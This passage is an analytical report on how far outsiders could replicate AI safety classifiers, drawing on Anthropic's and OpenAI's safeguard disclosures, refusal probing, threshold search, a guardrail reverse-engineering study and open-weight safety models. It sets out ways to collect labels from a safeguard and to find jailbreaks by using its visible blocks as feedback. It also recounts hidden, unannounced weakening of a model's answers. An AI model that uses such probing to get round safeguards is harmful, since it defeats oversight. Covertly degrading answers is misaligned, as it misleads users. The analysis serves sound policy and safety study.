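For chemical weapons, the restricted categories in the researchers' constitution include purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories, meant to limit false positives, include explaining high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training writes the examples, and another model removes any refusals that still appear. The researchers also mix in ordinary harmless requests.

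The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. Each training example therefore carries one label for the whole answer, harmful or harmless, and the classifier has to predict that label after every token. The quantity that training reduces is:

> Loss = λ × error in predicting the next token + sum, over all positions, of the error in predicting the label

The first term, weighted by λ, preserves the classifier's general language ability. The second trains it to recognize a harmful answer from its opening words. During training, the researchers gradually replace each token's score with the highest score so far, so that scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3 eventually count as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. This matches how the classifier is used, since a stopped answer cannot restart.

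This information is enough to build a stand-in, so premise 1 is true in a minimal sense, but it is not enough to reproduce any particular classifier, as the paper's own results show. The first prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It was also very robust. In a test with 405 invited red-teamers, no submitted jailbreak drew answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers then lengthened the list of harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds, varied the training data more and switched to a smaller underlying model. Applied to the same subject matter, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74 percent. A version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. An outsider who followed the general method could produce a classifier anywhere in that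 range, or outside it.

The paper also reports how the researchers set the improved system's thresholds. They tried many combinations and discarded those that blocked too many harmless requests. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the limits were 0.5 additional percentage points for longer conversations and 5 percent for single questions. On OR-Bench, a public set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the limit was 5 additional points. Of the remaining combinations, they chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks.

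This rule would help an imitator more than the thresholds themselves. A score of 0.5 from one classifier need not mean the same as 0.5 from another, so a leaked threshold is of little use without the classifier that produces the scores. But an imitator can apply an upper limit on false positives to any classifier. Developers therefore have reason to worry less about revealing the exact threshold and somewhat more about publishing detailed error rates on public test sets.

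The companies describe the systems in use in much less detail. Anthropic reports that the constitution behind its May 2025 classifiers had three categories: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but were relevant to its threat models. A replica would be most likely to make mistakes in the third category, and Anthropic does not explain in its account of the training which of those requests the classifiers learned to block.

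OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals on a mixture of synthetic, semi-synthetic and production data. It trains these refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers will not make the same mistakes. If that works, an outsider who knew exactly what the model refuses would still know little about the classifiers' errors.

### Two companies compared

The table sorts the contents of Anthropic's two reports from May 2025 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* by how much they give away.

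| Kind of fact | Detail | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Topics | Disclosed: biological weapons at first | Disclosed: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with examples |
| Scope | Threat scenarios | Withheld | Disclosed for cybersecurity, withheld for biology |
| Structure | Layers | Disclosed | Disclosed, including the order of the live checks |
| Performance | Results on misuse tests | Disclosed, partly for earlier classifiers | Disclosed for the model alone and with safeguards |
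| Performance | False positives in live traffic | Described loosely | Described loosely |
| Implementation | Training examples | Described loosely | Described loosely |
| Implementation | Written rules | Described loosely: three categories | Described loosely: a taxonomy with examples |
| Implementation | Thresholds and parameters | Withheld | Withheld |

The companies wrote these documents sixteen months apart and about different risks, but they publish and withhold much the same kinds of information. Both also keep a fuller internal version, and Anthropic says its public safeguards report is redacted. Two companies are too few to show what the rest of the industry publishes.

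The "described loosely" entries matter most to a replica builder, because they cover the facts that decide borderline cases. For example, Anthropic expected false positives to affect "a narrow range of traffic". OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. These statements are useful to customers, but they wouldn't let anyone predict which requests the safeguards will stop.

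### What a usage policy leaves undecided

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic says its policy restricts, at a minimum, catastrophic and high-harm uses, including content that could cause direct and severe harm to individuals. OpenAI's policies prohibit malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These rules are mostly about purposes and consequences, but a classifier's only input is text.

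A usage policy states what the developer wants to prevent, while the classifier's training and threshold determine what it actually blocks. The two can differ even when the classifier works as designed. For example, OpenAI's live monitors restrict help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment unless the user belongs to a vetted organization. A hospital virologist with no malicious purpose could comply with the usage policy and still get no answer.

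The pharmacology student from the earlier example learns that snake venom can lower blood pressure, then asks which component is responsible and how chemists turned the discovery into a pill. The request is harmless because it concerns the history of a common medicine. The usage policy, as Anthropic summarizes it, gives no reason to refuse.

The help pages are more specific, but they give a clear prediction only for Opus 5, which is that the question will not cause a fallback. For Fable 5, the list of fields where requests may fall back includes toxicology and drug design, and the question touches both. But the classifiers catch only "a large fraction" of dual-use biology requests, and Anthropic does not say which ones get through or whether it would count this question as dual-use. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic expects dual-use toxicology requests to fall back but says that customers can still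 use the model to learn about biology. The student's question fits both descriptions.

Suppose Fable 5's classifier gives the question a score of 0.4. Fable 5 would answer it if the threshold were 0.5, but Opus 5 would answer it if the threshold were 0.3. The policy and the help page are consistent with either outcome, so a replica builder still has to guess.

Lists of topics also conceal large changes. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, which sharply reduced fallbacks, but the help page shows this only as a date next to the biology entry. That entry still covers "a large fraction" of dual-use requests. The update reached Anthropic's own services on August 6, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms were to follow. For a time, the same question to the same model could get different treatment depending on where the customer had bought access.

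### Descriptions of systems no longer in use

In its safeguards report, Anthropic warns that the large-scale red-teaming results, including those from a public challenge, came from earlier classifiers that it never put into production. The deployed classifiers were smaller and aimed at a lower false positive rate, so Anthropic cautions that they might be less robust than the results suggest. The public challenge also concerned chemical weapons, not biological ones. Even a reader who understands every figure correctly could therefore end up modeling the earlier classifiers instead of the deployed ones.

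Anthropic did test the new classifiers on a collection of attacks from its bug bounty. The release candidate blocked 98.3 percent of them, compared with 93.1 percent for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This is evidence that the deployed system was at least as robust as the earlier one against known attacks. It is weaker evidence about new attacks, and almost no evidence about whether the two systems would treat the same borderline question alike.

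Even an accurate description of a deployed classifier can soon become outdated. Anthropic reported that it could train a replacement in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although putting it into production might take days. In one experiment, the company retrained a classifier on machine-written variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but false positives on advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, so retraining against attacks also changed how the classifier handled harmless requests. Anthropic's researchers have since changed the design itself, as Cunningham and colleagues describe.

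OpenAI's safeguards change quickly too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, about eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. A replica built from the September card would have needed revision before the end of the year.

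Some safeguard changes happen before any public document exists. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version of the model tested with its biology classifiers switched off. This version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, which earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same kind of test. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so anyone who looked only at the safeguard stack's final decisions on that test would not have noticed that one of its layers had changed.

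## What refusals and fallbacks reveal

Published documents don't settle whether Fable 5 would answer the pharmacology student's question about snake venom, but the student can find out in seconds by asking it and seeing which model replies. Either outcome gives someone building a replica a labelled example, which is a request paired with the target's decision. Developers train safety classifiers on labelled examples, and an outsider can train a copy the same way. Premise 1 of the argument for secrecy could therefore be true even of a developer that published nothing, if its visible decisions supplied enough labelled examples.

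### What one response discloses

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, users of Anthropic's apps see a notice that the model has switched, and the reply shows the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Customers who connect their own software through Anthropic's API also receive a category for the block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories for cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

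The category also helps show which layer acted. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the customer sees both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal as refusals, but the category identifies the classifier responsible. The field is sometimes empty, and then the customer can't tell whether a classifier or the model refused.

Such a response has five possible outcomes (four categories, or no block), so it carries at most about 2.3 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. It carries much less in ordinary use, because the outcome is usually easy to guess. If the classifiers block 5 percent of requests, the average is at most 0.39 bits. A person who picks requests whose outcome is uncertain learns more from each one, so systematic probing is much more productive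 than casual observation. Proofpoint's email filter exposed scores, but none of these responses includes one.

Labels can also mislead because Fable 5's classifiers may react to a file or a search result instead of anything the user typed, and a flagged request that remains in the conversation can trigger them again later. Labels go out of date, too. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a reporter recounts asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release. The question triggered a downgrade, but it got a normal answer a day later.

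### Finding a single threshold

Suppose a stack gives every request a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a hidden threshold of 0.4, and an outsider can submit a request with any score they like. They start at 0.5. The stack blocks that request, so the threshold must be lower. A request at 0.25 gets through, so the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each yes/no answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024, or about one part in a thousand.

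This method depends on reliable answers. If each answer had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, all ten would be right only 35 percent of the time, and one early mistake would send the rest of the search into the wrong half. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of getting all ten right to about 75 percent, but would take 30 requests instead of ten.

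The bigger problem is that text has no such scale. The outsider can't deliberately submit a request that scores 0.5, because they can't see the classifier's scores. They could arrange questions about venom from innocent to alarming, but the classifier might rank them differently, and a question about viruses has no obvious place on the list. Anthropic has published something a little like a scale for cybersecurity, where it trains its classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign. Four categories are far too few to guide a search like this one, and an outsider still has to guess which category a request belongs to.

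### Choosing among many possible rules

An outsider can instead list every rule that the target might plausibly follow and use labels to eliminate the wrong ones. A standard result in the theory of machine learning gives a number of labels that is enough:

> Labels = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

H is the number of candidate rules, and ln is the natural logarithm. The outsider will accept a rule that disagrees with the target on at most a share ε of requests, and a probability δ that their rule disagrees on more.

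In the proof, a rule is bad if it disagrees with the target on more than a share ε of requests. A bad rule matches the target on one randomly drawn request with probability below 1 − ε, and on all of m such requests with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most H bad rules, so the probability that any of them matches all m labels is below H × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

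Suppose the target's rule consists of 20 yes/no design choices, such as whether it blocks toxicology and whether it exempts school-level chemistry. That makes 2^20 possible rules, or about a million. About 1,690 labels are enough to get the error below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence.

If public documents settle eight of the 20 choices, only 4,096 candidates remain, and about 1,130 labels are enough. Each settled choice saves about 69 labels. The outsider would save more than all eight settled choices do by tolerating an error of 2 percent instead of 1, which halves the number of labels needed.

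The labels in this example would also be cheap. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* gives the model's launch price as $10 per million input tokens, so sending 1,690 requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $17, not counting the answers. Anthropic's charges for some blocked requests won't deter someone who needs only a few thousand labels at this price, though they matter more to someone who sends millions of requests.

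A prober who chooses requests carefully might need even fewer requests. The best possible request eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so 20 of them would single out one rule among 2^20, and 12 would be enough if documents had already settled eight choices. Whether such requests exist depends on the rules.

These figures assume that the true rule is on the list, and a real classifier's rule almost certainly isn't. Without that assumption, the outsider can aim only for the best rule on the list. A similar calculation shows that about 351,000 labels are enough to choose a rule whose error is within one percentage point of the best one's. Listing every possible classifier doesn't help, because a network with a billion 16-bit parameters can take so many forms that the first formula gives a figure of more than a trillion labels. That figure doesn't protect the developer, since networks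 usually learn from far fewer examples than such formulas require. The theory gives useful numbers for a short list of simple rules but almost no information about copying a real network.

The most important limitation is that the error rate ε holds only for requests like those in the sample. If the outsider samples ordinary traffic, of which the target blocks 1 percent, a rule that never blocks anything already comes close to satisfying the bound, which is the base-rate problem again. The problem is worse for rare requests. A type of request that makes up one in 100,000 requests in that traffic has less than a 2 percent chance of appearing among 1,690 labeled examples, and the replica could get every such request wrong without violating the guarantee.

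Attackers look for this kind of unusual request. They can make the bound apply to a different area by sampling from it, for example by using only advanced virology questions, but they cannot sample from jailbreaks that nobody has invented. The bound therefore supports premise 1 for everyday requests, but not the claim that a replica shares the target's blind spots.

The bound also assumes that the safeguard does not change. Most blocks on everyday requests that an outsider recorded before the August 2026 change to the biology classifier would no longer have applied afterwards. Changes can also increase false flags. In June, Anthropic introduced a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than its predecessor.

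### What one study copied

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a small open-weight model on responses from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They reported a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for under $85 in query costs, but they tested the model on only two data sets and could not see the actual guardrails.

The 92 percent score for "rule matching" measures how often the copy and the target chatbot gave the same answer to single-choice questions about values, which covered nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. Two chatbots with similar training might agree on many of these questions without any copying. The term "rule matching" suggests that the two made the same decisions on requests, but their agreement about values wouldn't show which requests a safeguard stops.

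Other results in the paper come closer to that. The copies sorted harmful from harmless prompts with an accuracy of 84 to 90 percent. This is respectable, but a copy's accuracy doesn't determine how often it agrees with the original. The researchers also used an open safety classifier to score the harmfulness of responses to a set of jailbreak prompts. ChatGPT's responses scored 0.025 and those of its best copy scored 0.201, about eight times as high, so by this measure the copy was a much weaker safeguard.

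It is also unclear whether the researchers copied a separate guardrail. Their title refers to a guardrail, which they describe as a stage that transforms the model's draft answer, though they allow that it may be built into the model. A chatbot might refuse because of its training, its system prompt or a separate filter, and the refusal can look the same in each case. The researchers therefore imitated the combined behavior of whole chatbots and cannot attribute it to a separate guardrail.

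Whether a refusal comes from the model's training or an external filter hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict what a stack will do, because a stack replica only has to match the stack's decisions, not its internals. It matters a great deal to someone looking for weaknesses, since the two can fail on different requests. Fable 5's API now removes much of this ambiguity by naming the classifier that fired, so a similar study of Fable 5 would start with better labels than Yao and colleagues had.

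### The hidden limits in Fable 5

A developer worried about labels can stop showing them. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 for requests about building frontier language models but stopped within two days.

Fable 5 came out on June 9 with a 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the next day, reproduces the card's controversial passage. Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken its help by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a light form of additional training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

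The launch announcement did not mention the hidden limit on AI development. It listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). It also promised that users would be informed of every fallback, but a hidden limit produces no block to report. The API guide by Bricken and colleagues, published the same day, had no category for AI development either.

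Anthropic said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also constrain the people most willing to break those terms.

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it did in other areas. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned".

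The most broadly applicable objection came from Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains some of its AI components himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) pointed out that after a bad answer he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had taken effect. Anthropic had given examples of frontier development but did not clearly define its boundary, and techniques that were once confined to AI laboratories are now common in ordinary software companies.

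Late on June 10, Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it in place. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the change in its June 11 changelog entry. As a further reason for keeping the restriction, Anthropic said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

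Anthropic's developer account explained why the safeguards were originally invisible in a post that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Outsiders can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. In the rest of the post, which appears in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warns that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

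This is a developer's own statement that visible decisions help people get past its safeguards. There is little reason to doubt that Anthropic meant it: although the company was defending an unpopular choice, the same statement committed it to a change that it expected to annoy customers.

### What silence buys

Many automated methods of finding jailbreaks work by trial and error, so they need feedback on which attempts succeed. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives this as the best argument for hiding a block, and mentions a UK AI Security Institute method that found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers by using their visible decisions as feedback. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, similarly argues that a visible downgrade gives everyone "an oracle" for the classifier, so the developer has to compensate by blocking a wider range of requests.

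Hiding a block doesn't make it impossible to get a label, but each label takes more requests. Suppose a hidden limit lowers the model's success rate on some task from 80 to 60 percent. A tester would notice a visible block after one request, but by the usual statistical standards they would need about 80 attempts with the hidden limit and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need access to the model without the limit, which customers don't have.

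Readers of the essay disagreed about how much this would hinder a capable adversary. One commenter predicted that Chinese developers would spend a few hours studying the pattern and then treat weakened answers exactly like refusals. Another replied that people who had never seen the model's full ability might find the weakened version hard to recognize. The reply seems right for a new model, but the weakened version would become easier to recognize once adversaries could compare it with rival models of similar strength.

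The essay also raises the question of why, if silence protects so well, Anthropic used visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do the most harm. Anthropic's explanation suggests that silence mostly saved engineering time. The company already had robust classifiers for those two fields, and silence let it launch the new restriction without waiting for a classifier of the same quality.

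Giving up the silence may have weakened the restriction only slightly. By September, Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. But the list only compares categories with one another, and Anthropic has not published how often people got past the restriction before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the silence provided.

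### What silence costs

People can appeal only decisions they know about. After the reversal, Anthropic told customers they could report a mistaken flag through a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests. It said it uses these reports to tune the classifiers. If a limit is hidden, nobody reports its mistakes, so the developer loses this evidence that its classifier is too broad. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that the limit could then grow without anyone outside the company noticing.

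One person who commented on the essay after the reversal said that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 while they were checking possibly faulty mathematics in a machine learning paper. They said the work was good enough that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

Hidden limits also distort research results. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the benchmark tasks it answers itself, but 20 percent of the tasks trigger a fallback to a model that solves only 60 percent of them. The overall score is 84 percent. If the fallbacks are visible, a researcher can report all of these numbers. Otherwise, the researcher will publish 84 percent as the ability of a single model and will probably explain the score incorrectly.

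Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same parameters, but in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. Readers can interpret this gap because Anthropic has publicly attributed Fable 5's lower scores on certain benchmarks to its safeguards, including fallback to Opus 4.8.

Even a fallback that is meant to be visible is easy to miss. Bricken and colleagues explain that once a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to the weaker model with no marker in the reply. The response data and the usage record still show which model answered. Researchers who relied on the markers alone would attribute some of Opus's answers to Fable 5, so they need to check the model for every turn.

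The damage to trust is harder to measure but may be the most serious harm. Mowshowitz argues that a limit affecting 0.03 percent of requests does far more damage if people worry about 3 percent of them, and that a visible downgrade in ten times as many cases would be less disruptive. A rough calculation supports him. If 5 percent of Fable 5's answers are poor for ordinary reasons and hidden limits spoil another 0.03 percent, the limits account for only about 0.6 percent of poor answers, and an average customer who blamed them would nearly always be wrong.

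The effect would be much larger for the organizations that Anthropic had in mind. If they sent 1 percent of all traffic and received all of the weakened answers, the limits would affect 3 percent of their requests and account for more than a third of their poor answers. Without a clear boundary, customers could not know which group they were in. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that, when asked, almost none of the author's friends in AI safety research could say whether their work would trigger the limits, and that they were very hesitant to use the model at all.

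Mowshowitz points out that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users cannot see, since training a model to avoid a subject also leaves no notice. That is true, so no developer can announce every influence on an answer. But a developer knows when it weakens a particular reply at the moment of answering, and could easily report it.

On balance, the case for announcing blocks is stronger. Silence hurts honest users most, because a determined adversary can run hundreds of comparisons and they have no reason to. A developer can still limit what an announcement gives away. Anthropic's current arrangement discloses that a block occurred and its broad category, but not the score, the threshold or the words that caused the block.

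### Auditors need the same labels

An auditor holding a developer to account collects labels just as an attacker does. An auditor checking whether a stack blocks medical questions more often in Spanish than in English would send matched questions in both languages and compare the decisions. The reporter who asked Fable 5 about protein was running a very small audit. The map of refusals that an audit produces is a partial replica of the target, whatever the auditor intends to do with it.

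Modest amounts of probing tend to help auditors more than attackers. An auditor usually wants to know how a safeguard treats ordinary people with ordinary questions, and a random sample is a good way to measure this. If a stack blocks 5 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen harmless questions, the auditor can put the true rate between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. An attacker wants the rare request that gets past the safeguard, and the same 1,000 labels are little help in finding it.

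Measures against probing affect auditors as well as attackers. Both groups pay when developers charge for blocked requests, and auditors often have less money. Account bans are a greater danger to auditors. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the usage policy as one reason for a ban, and an auditor has to send harmful requests to test whether a stack stops them. The auditor's account may look like an attacker's to the developer until the auditor explains who they are.

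## How well open-weight safety models stand in for closed ones

Someone who has read the documents and collected some labels still needs a model to make the decisions. They may not have to train one, because several companies release safety models with open weights. The companies intend these models as filters for other people's products, but an outsider could also use one in a replica. If an open model already makes much the same decisions as the closed safeguard, premise 1 of the argument for secrecy needs little further support.

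An open model can be related to a closed safeguard in three ways:

- The same developer made both by the same method. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has this relation to Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses inside its own safeguard stack.
- Another developer followed the closed safeguard's published method. The company Astroware AI built its HaloGuard models this way, using Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers.
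- The two merely do the same task. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron safety models all sort harmful text from harmless text, as the classifiers around Claude and GPT-6 Astra do.

### How gpt-oss-safeguard works

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy along with the content to check. The model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, then returns a conclusion and its reasoning. Users can change the rules by editing the policy. An ordinary safety classifier has to be retrained when the policy changes, because it learns from labelled examples without being given the policy behind them.

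OpenAI released the model in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b, and calls it "an open-weight implementation" of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content under written policies, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16 percent of its total compute for this kind of reasoning.

An outsider can therefore paste in a policy and start getting decisions the same day. Whether the decisions resemble OpenAI's is another matter.

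### What the scores measure

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the open models with Safety Reasoner on three tests. In the internal test, the model receives several policies at once and labels each text under all of them. The model gets a text right only if every label matches the reference answer.

The other two tests use public data: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, a collection of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot. OpenAI scored these by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags):

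> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Model | Exact multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (closed) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (the general model behind the larger one) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look low because a model gets credit for a text only if all its labels for that text are correct. If each text came with five policies and a model labelled each one independently, 85.7 percent accuracy per label would produce a score of 46.3 percent, and 87.8 percent would produce 52.2 percent. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that the gap between models on any single label could be small.

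The larger open model comes close to the closed tool in quality. OpenAI says the difference between them on the 2022 set is not statistically significant, and the open model trails by two points on ToxicChat. On the internal test, the extra training closed about 70 percent of the gap between the general model and Safety Reasoner.

None of this determines how often the two models make the same decision. Given the limits on agreement explained earlier, models that label 46.3 and 52.2 percent of texts exactly right could give identical labels on up to 94.1 percent of them. They could also agree on none, because a text with several labels can be mislabelled in many ways.

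Equal F1 scores don't show that two classifiers agree, either. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful items. One classifier flags 83 of them plus 17 harmless items, and another flags 71 of them and no harmless items. Both have an F1 of 83 percent, yet they disagree on at least 29 items. OpenAI ran both models on the same texts, so it could count how often they agree, but the technical report doesn't include that count.

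The scores also overstate how well an outsider could do. On the 2022 set, OpenAI gave the models its own internal safety policies, and for ToxicChat it wrote a short prompt adapted from some of them. An outsider would have to guess that text. The public sets also cover general moderation and toxic conversation, whereas defenders of secrecy worry about safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI trained the open models without any additional biology or cybersecurity data.

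### What the download leaves out

The most important missing piece is the set of policies. In March 2026 OpenAI published policies for protecting teenagers that users can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard, covering six topics, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges. But OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says these do not reflect the full extent of the company's internal policies or safeguards. It also says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, which a replica builder would have to do.

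An outsider who got the substance of a policy right could still get different decisions by wording it differently. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested this on general models acting as judges, among them GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku. Adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5 to 10.5 percent of verdicts. When the researchers reworded policies, the verdicts that changed were mostly on different items for different models. For every pair of models, fewer than a fifth of the items that flipped for either one flipped for both. So how a wording affects the replica is a poor guide to how it affects the target, at least when the two are unrelated models. Nobody has published the same test for gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner, which might behave more alike.

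The open model also lacks the faster classifiers that select what Safety Reasoner reviews in fields such as biology, and these classifiers miss some harmful requests. Suppose they send the reasoner 95 percent of harmful biology requests and it blocks 90 percent of those. Together they miss 14.5 percent, and about a third of those misses are requests the reasoner never read. A replica made from the reasoner alone would not reveal that third.

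OpenAI also leaves it to users of the open model to decide how, if at all, to act on its conclusions. In its own products, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation instead of making the user wait, and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe. The company often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. It could therefore block a request one month and answer the same request the next, without changing the model that judged it.

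OpenAI warns that the open model's reasoning can include invented material, such as language that reflects neither OpenAI's own policies nor the one the user supplied. An imitator who reads that reasoning to recover the internal policies could therefore be misled.

Collecting labels from the target may help an imitator more than refining a policy. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. That finding concerns accuracy, but training on that many of the target's decisions would probably also bring closer agreement with the target than refining a policy would.

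### Following Anthropic's recipe

Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, but others can follow its published method. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes what the company believes is the first open-weight version. Astroware wrote its own constitution, with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. It generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary as each harmful subcategory, so that the classifier would not learn to rely on alarming words alone.

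The smaller model has 0.8 billion parameters and, once the data was ready, took eight hours to train on two Nvidia H100 chips. It averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public tests of harmful prompts. Among the open models of its size or larger that the company compared, only the company's own 4-billion-parameter version scored higher. This shows that an outsider can use the published recipe, with a good deal of extra work on the data, to train a strong classifier with modest compute.

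HaloGuard doesn't reproduce Anthropic's classifier, because it enforces Astroware's rules, which cover far more subjects than the weapons rules in Anthropic's original research. The choice of rules strongly affects how borderline cases are classified. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases in which its classifier disagreed with a benchmark and concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5 percent of them. For example, one benchmark had labeled "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, but the reviewers considered it an obvious joke. Because they judged by HaloGuard's own constitution, the figure partly reflects differences between its rules and the benchmark's. Someone building a replica of a closed classifier also works from rules that differ from the target's, and can't tell by how much.

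Copies that follow the recipe can also have faults of their own. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a companion model that checks answers as they are generated. A first version classified only 13.9 percent of 332 answer pairs correctly. Each pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, and the model usually flagged both or neither because its output depended on the prompt rather than the answer. This happened because nearly 98 percent of the unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier seldom needed the rest of the answer. A second round of training raised its average F1 on six tests of answer classification from 72.8 to 83.6.

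An attacker who studied the first version might have mistaken that behavior for a weakness of the method, and therefore of Anthropic's classifiers. Whether Anthropic's classifiers ever behaved that way depends on training data that outsiders have not seen. The labels also differ. Lenin and colleagues label the part of an answer before the harm begins as safe, while the 2025 Anthropic classifier learned to predict from the start whether the full answer would be harmful. The two classifiers may therefore cut off an answer at different points even when they agree that it is harmful.

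HaloGuard is still closer to Anthropic's design than a policy-reading model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues tried classifiers that worked from a prompt early on, but chose trained ones because they were cheaper to run and let the team fix vulnerabilities systematically.

### Models that share only the task

Most open safety models have no known connection to a particular closed safeguard. The table gives average F1 scores for detecting harmful answers on six English tests. Lenin and colleagues measured their own model and took the other scores from earlier reports, so small differences mean little.

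| Open model | Developer | Closest known relation to a closed safeguard | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | Astroware AI | Anthropic's published method | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B) | Alibaba | Task only | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | Mistral | Task only | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | OpenAI | OpenAI's own method | 80.9 |
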